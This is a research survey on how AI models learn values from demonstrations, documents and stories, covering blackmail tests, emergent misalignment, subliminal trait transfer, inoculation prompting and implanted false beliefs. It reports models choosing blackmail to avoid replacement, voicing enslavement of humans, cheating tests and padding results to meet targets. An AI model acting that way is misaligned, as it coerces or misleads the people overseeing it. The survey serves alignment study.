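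Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but two of their sample responses suggest a more cautious reading. In one, written without the extra instruction, a model that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system and says that doing so would compromise its integrity, so even the plain demonstrations included some reasons. In the other, written with the instruction, a model considers falsifying performance data because of an unfair comparison. It refuses, but it also plans to document the comparison and raise it through proper channels. The instruction therefore changed what the model did as well as how fully it explained itself. To isolate the effect of reasons, an experiment would have to keep every action the same and add or remove only the explanation.

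### Advice to people in a dilemma

Training on scenarios that resemble a test may also teach the model to pass the test without improving elsewhere, and developers can then no longer use the test to detect the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore created a data set in which the user has the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

In one of these conversations, a security engineer for an electricity grid faces attacks that move faster than staff can approve responses. Any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network needs human approval, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, saying the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests automating the measures that are easy to reverse, keeping human approval for the most disruptive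 ones, and finding out what went wrong in the earlier outage. Nobody in the conversation threatens to shut down an AI, and Claude has no opportunity to blackmail anyone.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered misconduct in the three tests to about 1%. Getting the same result with test-like scenarios and well-reasoned responses took about 85 million tokens. The model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario also changed. When models choose blackmail, their reasoning is often that being decommissioned would stop them from pursuing their goal. After the advice training, the model's response listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted being replaced because the company's leaders had the authority to make that decision.

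The model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on test-like scenarios on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers more kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues point to a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to use the newer methods. Those two models differ in other ways, so the experiment with the advice is better evidence.

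The quality of the advice made a large difference. Claude drafted each user's request and improved it. It then wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote that answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. The misconduct rate was 2% without the improvements to the requests, a change within the margin of error, but 19% without the final rewriting, hardly better than the original 22%.

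This complicates the case for reasons, because the answers that hadn't been rewritten were also ethical advice from a model told to follow the constitution, and probably gave reasons too. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the tone, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Each answer is also a demonstration, because it shows the model behaving well towards a user. The success of the advice therefore shows that carefully written demonstrations with reasons can change how a model acts in a very different setting, but not that statements of principle work better than demonstrations.

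Varied training material can help even without added reasons. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety training and made the system prompts more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. The model's behaviour in the three tests still improved faster than with the original material.

### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

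Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution more directly, through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that describe facts, values or rules in the style of its pretraining data. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into thousands of subtypes, and drafted several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude then revised the drafts. Some of the documents criticise the constitution, since a realistic collection would include criticism.

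When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, models learned the facts about the constitution less well. The researchers suspect that models have already learned to pick up information from documents, but may learn from unfamiliar answers in a chat that the assistant makes things up.

The collection also included fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model can treat a dramatic test scenario as the opening of a story and continue it with the kind of AI familiar from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore generated stories about AIs that follow the constitution. Stories can include a character's reasons as well as its actions. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult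 conversations.

Training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models had otherwise received only a little general chat training, so these figures aren't comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. The constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios, so this is a stronger case of generalisation from principles than the email tests, where the specification covered self-preservation at length. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, although a later section discusses whether a model that can recite a principle also holds it.

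It isn't clear which part of the material was responsible. Many of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or handling criticism calmly, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The amount also mattered, since blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

### Does the lesson survive further training?

Developers usually give a model a lot of reinforcement learning after this stage, which could undo what the model has learned. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by further training four versions of a small Claude model with rewards for harmless behaviour. One version had previously trained only on general material, while the other three had also trained on documents about the constitution. The improvements from the documents lasted throughout the further training.

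Two other studies found that the effects of training on documents faded. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs choose to behave badly, and gave a third copy no such documents. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other questions, without any safety training.

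On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and no worse than the third. On one test, the copy trained on the bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on the good ones. In tests with tools, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made safety problems more noticeable to the model, whichever choice the fictional AI made.

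The other study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found that the advantage from training on value documents disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that preserving such values may require deliberate measures.

These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. The further training in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmlessness, which supported the documents, while the later training in the other two experiments had nothing to do with the values in question. OpenAI's documents described individual choices by fictional AIs rather than a specification for the model itself, and no demonstrations of the intended values followed. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had much less effect than documents with demonstrations. Still, most training that makes a model more capable is unrelated to its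 values, so OpenAI's experiment raises a practical problem that Anthropic's doesn't rule out.

### A test on another company's model

Most of the favourable results come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The company's researchers trained its own models and judged them largely with its own tests. They acknowledge that other organisations might get different results and that scores near zero on these tests don't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

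The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since adapted the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, on single-question conversations in which it shows those traits, or on both. It then used four tests that differed from the conversations. In the first, Gemini played a therapist whose client, played by another model, tried to get it to confirm delusions. In the second, it was under pressure to break rules to meet performance targets. The third was a version of the test in which an agent faces a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, another model spent five turns trying to make Gemini act against a particular trait.

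The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, with effects ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of them, and often added to the effect of the conversations. The model's general abilities changed little. These results independently support the training recipe, but the team didn't compare demonstrations with and without reasons, so it didn't test the central claim of *Teaching Claude Why*.

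Documents were also much harder to use than conversations. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and early versions often damaged the model's other abilities. Models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The trait document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects that this explanation helped, because a short list had produced documents that forced the traits into situations where they didn't belong. It didn't test the explanation's effect separately.

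The demonstrations had a different weakness, which was that they could teach the model to overuse a behaviour. The team once tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable alone, but nearly every one ended with a question to the user, and the model began asking for clarification even when asked what 1+1 is. The team now has a language model search each data set for patterns that appear too often. The team also mixes the demonstrations with ordinary training data in which the trait being taught isn't needed.

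## What do examples carry that words leave out?

Gemini's clarifying question about 1+1 repeated a pattern that its trainers had unintentionally put into the demonstrations. Examples can contain patterns that their author never stated or even noticed. This is a danger when the patterns are unwanted, but it could also be useful, because people have many skills they can't explain.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can know more than they can tell, and called this tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked his readers to describe the aroma of coffee, and whether they failed because they lacked the words. If words can't express some kinds of knowledge, a teacher has to pass them on by example. But an explanation of a skill may exist even if the expert can't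 give it.

### A minute of instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, about a month before features such as the rooster's comb appear. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and look at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts say in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

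Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers about their training. They had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked the results, which is much like supervised learning. They estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and they took two to six years to reach their best.

Biederman had looked at a published set of pictures of the bump, on and off, for almost two decades without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

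They tested this rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted 18 pictures, and half the participants then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions. The page explained how to find the bump, compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon, and described the female shape as flat or like an upside-down pine tree. It also included a few sample pictures. The readers' accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while those who retook the test without instructions got slightly worse. The professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

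The beginners also started to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on individual pictures rose from .21 before the instructions to .82 afterwards, so the rule probably captures much of what the professionals were doing.

A minute of reading didn't turn beginners into professionals, however. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, which explains about half of the gap between the professionals' 72% and their accuracy at work. Professionals can also press on a live chick to see the shape more clearly, and handling the birds is itself a skill. Biederman and Shiffrar think the rule fails for some rare chicks, which sexers have to recognise from experience with similar birds. They suggest an album of labelled pictures to speed up that part of the training.

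The experts' knowledge was therefore tacit, but someone else could put most of it into words. Somebody first had to find the feature that mattered, and people who have learned only from examples may never have needed to identify it. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule for telling tanks apart in a set of drawings. If the back of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact.

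### Concepts that language models can't pass on

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a concept one language model can convey to another. The first model, the transmitter, gets a prompt that describes a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and uses it to label a set of texts. The second model, the receiver, sees only the texts and their labels, and tries to write a prompt that would produce the same labels. The transmitter then labels new texts with each prompt. If the labels match, the receiver has recovered the concept.

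The researchers scored the match by mutual information, the number of bits that one set of labels provides about the other. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, two sets of labels that agree on 90% of the texts share about 0.53 bits, two that agree on 60% share about 0.03, and two that agree on half share none.

The study covered 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers tested pairs drawn from 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion weights, and searched for the best prompt for each pair. They then plotted how recovery of each concept changed with model capability. For comparison, they used rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

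| How well models convey the concept | Number of concepts | Most distinctive type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as well as the checkable rules | 321 | Patterns within a small part of the text | The setup and punchline of a joke |
| Still improving with more capable models | 884 | Structure of the whole text | Whether a story's invented world is coherent |
| Levelling off below the checkable rules | 65 | Identity and social groups | Comic voice |

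Spangher and colleagues predict that future models will be able to convey many of the concepts in the second group if current trends continue. The third group is more varied than the table suggests. Concepts about identity and social groups make up only 23% of it, and another 15% depend on other things outside the text. The limit seems robust, because all 65 concepts stayed below the comparison rules even with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the other models.

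People often agree about these concepts. The researchers found earlier studies of human judgement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 76% of those. For example, trained annotators mostly agree about whom a dark-humour meme is mocking. People may agree because they share a culture, so this doesn't show that they could explain the concepts to each other. Human agreement is also a poor guide to what models can convey. In the other two groups, people agreed poorly on 53% of the concepts for which the researchers found studies.

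Adding labelled examples to definitions made little difference on average, although the researchers had expected that examples might succeed where definitions failed. They added four labelled texts, two "yes" and two "no", to the definition of each of 449 concepts. Average recovery rose by only .006 bits with two of the larger models, about the difference between 60% and 61% agreement, and fell slightly with three smaller models. One of the two larger models improved by more than the usual noise on 42 concepts and the other on 43, but only four concepts improved this much in both, about as many as chance would produce.

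These results come from examples in a prompt, so we can infer little from them about training. The receiver had to write a rule, so the method could miss anything in the examples that a rule can't express. Spangher and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the receiver include examples in its own prompt, but recovery was lower than without them. They didn't fine-tune a model on, say, thousands of jokes that people had labelled for comic voice. Their labels came from language models, and if the transmitter doesn't understand comic voice, its labels can't teach the concept.

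### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model much more than the trainer intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the responses were code without any comment.

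The model learned the task and wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, a pattern that Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. In some conversations it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions. When the researchers asked it eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

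The size of the effect depends on the questions and the answer format. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. The GPT-4o model misbehaved more when it had to answer in a code-like format.

The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the security flaws, for example to teach a class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did a model trained on secure code. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. An assistant that secretly gives a user flawed code seems malicious, but it is being helpful if the user asked for the flaws. As in the experiment with the cheese preferences, the examples fit more than one explanation, and the model generalised from one of them.

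Betley and colleagues got a similar result from lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil and misaligned, asked it to continue number sequences, and removed the instruction before using the results as training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

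Researchers still disagree about why such narrow examples have broad effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe three lines of explanation:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains.
- The model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply.
- Something about the training process favours a broad change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, cites an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than misbehaving on one task alone.

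Nadaf tested the first explanation on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model read the same responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Before any harmful training, the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts was similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then blocked that pattern while fine-tuning the model on bad examples, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the pattern to the original model without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

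This is good evidence that the model had a general representation of a reckless speaker and that the training used it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. But in Nadaf's experiment, blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't isolate the broad lesson. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of a stated purpose. The versions trained on insecure code for educational use misbehaved at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as those trained on the original examples (1.8% to 5.2%).

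A single rate of misconduct can hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. Earlier research had also suggested that the kind of misconduct depends on the training data, since training on insecure code led to more control-seeking and training on wrong advice led to more directly harmful recommendations.

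Adding good examples can prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which it appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training examples. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduced it, even when those examples came from a different field.

### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which people can't find any sign of it, unlike insecure programs, whose flaws a person can find by inspection. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue number sequences. They kept 10,000 responses that contained only numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. When they asked the new copy for its favourite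 animal, its answer was "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used as a teacher a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666, from its sequences. A student trained on the remaining sequences still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The rate was about 8% when the student trained on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after filters had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

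The numbers had no effect when Cloud and colleagues put them in the prompt, whereas the facts about invented celebrities had worked much better in the prompt than in fine-tuning. The numbers contained nothing that a model could use just by reading it, and they affected the model only by changing its weights.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the first weight determines the model's preference for owls, and the sum of both weights determines which numbers it writes. The teacher and the student both start with weights of zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight to 1, so the sum is also 1. When the student is then trained to match the teacher's numbers, gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until they add up to 1. The student's first weight is now 0.5, so its preference for owls is half as strong as the teacher's, although its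 training data never mentioned owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. For a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the main step is

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here $\Delta\theta_T$ is a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, $\Delta\theta_S$ is the student's first step towards imitating the teacher, and $\eta$ is the size of that step. The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight at the shared starting point. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever data it trains on. Unless the two directions are exactly at right angles, which is rare, the student also gets better at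 whatever the teacher had learned.

The proof covers only small steps from the same starting point, and the first experiments seemed to confirm that a shared starting point was necessary. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began with the same weights, but not reliably between other pairs of different models. Later research has found exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a set of small open models that includes versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. It compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column shows how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became in the runs where the student beat every control.

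| Pythia teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A common origin therefore makes the transfer much stronger in these models, but it isn't essential. The effect also appeared between models of different sizes and designs. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

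The advantage of a common origin disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the students wrote themselves, as in one version of context distillation. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of the signal is easier to identify here, because the teacher makes words for the favourite animal more probable even though the text doesn't mention it. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

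It is harder to say how the number sequences carry the preference. A teacher that likes a certain animal may use some numbers more often than others, which could explain part of the transfer. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences with the same number frequencies as the teacher's, and these produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models. They produced only 5% to 36% in another family of models, where the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions other proposals, in which particular tokens carry the signal, and notes that the effect seems fragile.

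Two other explanations conflict with these results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It reports that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, but Tang and colleagues observed it then too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same internal connections between preferences and numbers, and must therefore start from the same weights. Transfer between different Pythia models is much weaker, which fits the first claim, but if the second were true there would be none.

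Companies often train models on text that their earlier models wrote. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to write much of the ethical training material described in the previous section. If the two models share an origin, the text could pass on good or bad traits of the model that wrote it, and no reader would notice them. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations also consider where a model and its training data came from.

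### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A trainer can also change what a model learns from a set of examples by adding an instruction to them, without changing the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. The model then answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

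The proposed explanation is that a model learns mainly from responses it had given a low probability. Suppose it can respond only in English or Spanish. A Spanish example then pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to one minus the probability it already gave Spanish. If the instruction raises that probability from 1% to 95%, the push becomes about 20 times weaker (0.05 instead of 0.99). The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them.

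Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching another model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. The wording also has to describe the unwanted behaviour. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

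To prevent emergent misalignment, the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. Models trained this way on insecure code and two other data sets gave far fewer misaligned answers, although they still learned the narrow behaviour. This may also be why insecure code written for a security class does less harm, since the request already explains the flaws and the model doesn't have to become more malicious to predict them.

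An inoculation is useful when a trainer knows what is wrong with the examples but can't easily replace them. For instance, every solution in a set of programming exercises might cheat by returning the answers needed to pass the tests. Another paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommends explicitly asking for such behaviour during training, and reports that models then learn less of it while keeping the skills the trainer wants.

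Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, although that wording hadn't appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring a behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state like the one during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity of wording. A trainer who checks only prompts that look like the inoculation could therefore miss others that bring the behaviour back.

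Some of the benefit may also come simply from changing the prompt. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out that a model can learn a behaviour but show it only when its prompt resembles the training prompts. Removing the instruction could therefore weaken everything the model learned from those examples, including the behaviours it was meant to learn. This may be why the inoculation against Spanish also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals.

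Suppressing a bad behaviour doesn't necessarily teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined models that agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer rejects the claim and gives the right number, but inoculated models rarely did both.

Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that the technique gives only partial protection when a model learns to exploit loopholes in reinforcement learning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends setting aside even a few clean examples and training on them with ordinary prompts, so that the model also learns how to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

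## How can a teacher tell whether a lesson was learned?

An inoculated model can pass every check its trainer runs and still misbehave when a differently worded prompt triggers its old behaviour. Anyone who teaches a rule has a similar problem, because a learner can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. There are at least three kinds of test to distinguish.

| Test | What a pass looks like in the gardening task |
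|---|---|
| Reciting the rule | Asked whether botanical gardens count as gardening, the model answers no |
| Familiar cases | The model labels a new visitor page from a botanical garden "not gardening" |
| Unfamiliar cases where the rule is costly | The model keeps to the definition in a different kind of job, although this means missing a target |

Suppose the company turns the model into an agent and asks it to collect 500 gardening pages by evening. It finds 488, and the only pages left are for visitors to botanical gardens. It should hand over the 488 pages and explain the shortfall. But training may have produced the rule "leave out botanical gardens, unless that means missing a target". A model with this rule can still state the definition correctly, because the definition was in its training text. It also labels every visitor page correctly in an ordinary test, which sets no target.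 When asked for 500 pages, however, it includes 12 visitor pages to reach the target.

In the middle of a long job, the model may not have recognised the pages as botanical gardens, or it may have recognised them and included them anyway. The owner can investigate by showing it the same 12 pages separately and asking for labels. If the labels are right, the model can apply the definition, and the problem arises during the job. Interactive machine teaching doesn't cover problems that arise this way, because the teacher looks for mistakes on new pages but the task is still just to label them.

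### The pupil who goes on differently

No number of tests can prove that a learner has the intended rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this with a pupil learning to write out number series, in a passage that Ginsborg discusses in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. The pupil follows the order "+2" correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher tells him to look at how he began, he replies that he went on in the same way. He could have recited "add two" at any point, and he would have passed any test on numbers below 1000.

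Saul Kripke turned such cases into a general challenge in a 1982 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke calls quaddition:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

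Now they have to work out 68 + 57. The correct answer is 125 if they have always meant addition by "plus", and 5 if they have always meant quaddition.

This resembles the earlier puzzle, where 288 quintillion functions fitted three observations, but that puzzle arose only from a lack of evidence. Kripke's sceptic assumes we know everything about the person's past behaviour and thoughts, and still asks which fact makes it true that they meant addition. If there is no such fact, no test could discover it.

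A stated rule needs interpretation just as examples do. Suppose that, instead of a list of sums, the person learned a general instruction, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. They have counted only a limited number of heaps, so they could mean something strange by "count" that differs from ordinary counting only for larger heaps. Explaining "count" takes more words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those.

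Some philosophers say that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum. One difficulty is that some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so nobody seems to be disposed to answer correctly. Simon Blackburn replies that people can still have the disposition, just as a fragile glass is disposed to break even in places it will never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without becoming a different kind of thing, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such large numbers. Mistakes are another difficulty. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that an error, but if her dispositions determine her rule, she is correctly following a different one.

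The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is based on agreement with a community rather than on a fact about the individual. The community counts someone as meaning addition if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough, which is useful to know about a grocer, for example, when buying apples. Critics object that complying with a community's standard itself requires following a rule, so the solution relies on the notion it was meant to replace. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that can't be explained in other terms. If they are right, the sceptic is wrong, but teachers still have no new way to detect that fact.

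George Wilson concludes that what people mean gets settled only over time. This fits the gardening owner, who had no view about pruning classes until one came up. The definition had no settled answer at that point, so a model that disagreed with the owner wouldn't have been wrong, and the disagreement wouldn't show that the lesson had failed.

Teachers don't need to resolve the debate, because they only have to rule out the wrong rules that a learner might realistically have. In the set of eight objects, for instance, two well-chosen questions are enough to check for "red" if the learner considers only single features. Human pupils tend to generalise as their teachers would, which keeps the list of realistic mistakes short. Teachers have less reason to assume this about a language model, since one that was trained to write insecure code went on to say that AI should enslave humans. A good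 test uses cases where a likely wrong rule and the right one give different answers, such as a job with a target. Asking the learner to restate the rule in other words is less useful, since Wittgenstein's pupil could probably do that too.

### What a model recites and what it does

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution might memorise the text without adopting it. They tested experimental models on factual recall, on open-ended questions about values, and in the blackmail scenario. Models with better recall tended to blackmail less and to give better answers to the open-ended questions. The researchers concluded that the models had absorbed some of the content.

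That is reasonable, but the correlation doesn't show that recall is a good substitute for the other tests. The models had trained on different amounts of material, and more material could improve recall and conduct separately. Kutasov and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on open-ended questions, and they can't fully explain why.

Models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't fully identify with the character called Claude. The difference remained after training on good demonstrations and was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A question about Claude may test only what the model knows about a character, much as a reader can answer questions about Hamlet's opinions. The "you" version comes closer to testing the model's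 own values, although it still tests only what the model says.

### How firmly does a model hold an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a more thorough set of tests using false facts. If a model starts to use a false fact, the new training is the likely reason, whereas it could have learned a true one in pretraining. The team gave a Llama model with 70 billion weights 24 of these facts, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers used three criteria for how deeply the model believed a fact:

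- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that relate to it only indirectly.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact after examining it critically or facing a direct challenge.
- **Internal representation:** the model's internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for statements it learned as true.

To test generality, the researchers asked the model for things like software for a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

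The teaching method made a large difference. When the researchers put the fact in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights directly, one short statement at a time, seldom produced a belief that carried over to other tasks. Synthetic document fine-tuning, with 40,000 generated documents and as many ordinary web pages, worked best. Models trained this way applied most of the facts widely and defended them in debate, sometimes with supporting details from the documents. In a separate test with a Qwen model, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning had almost no effect on the false beliefs.

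The documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A teacher's judgement of whether the lesson had succeeded would therefore depend on which test they chose.

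Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They first trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted facts as true, and the real facts these had replaced as false. They then gave a smaller model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained stricter probes to find any consistent difference. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events too recent for the model's original training data.

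A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the stricter probes may have relied on traces of the generated documents' style, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The study also covered only isolated facts, not values. Believing in a hotter oven doesn't stop a model from completing its task, so these tests provide little evidence about whether it would follow a principle that required it to leave a task unfinished.

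### An agent that called its own attack harmful

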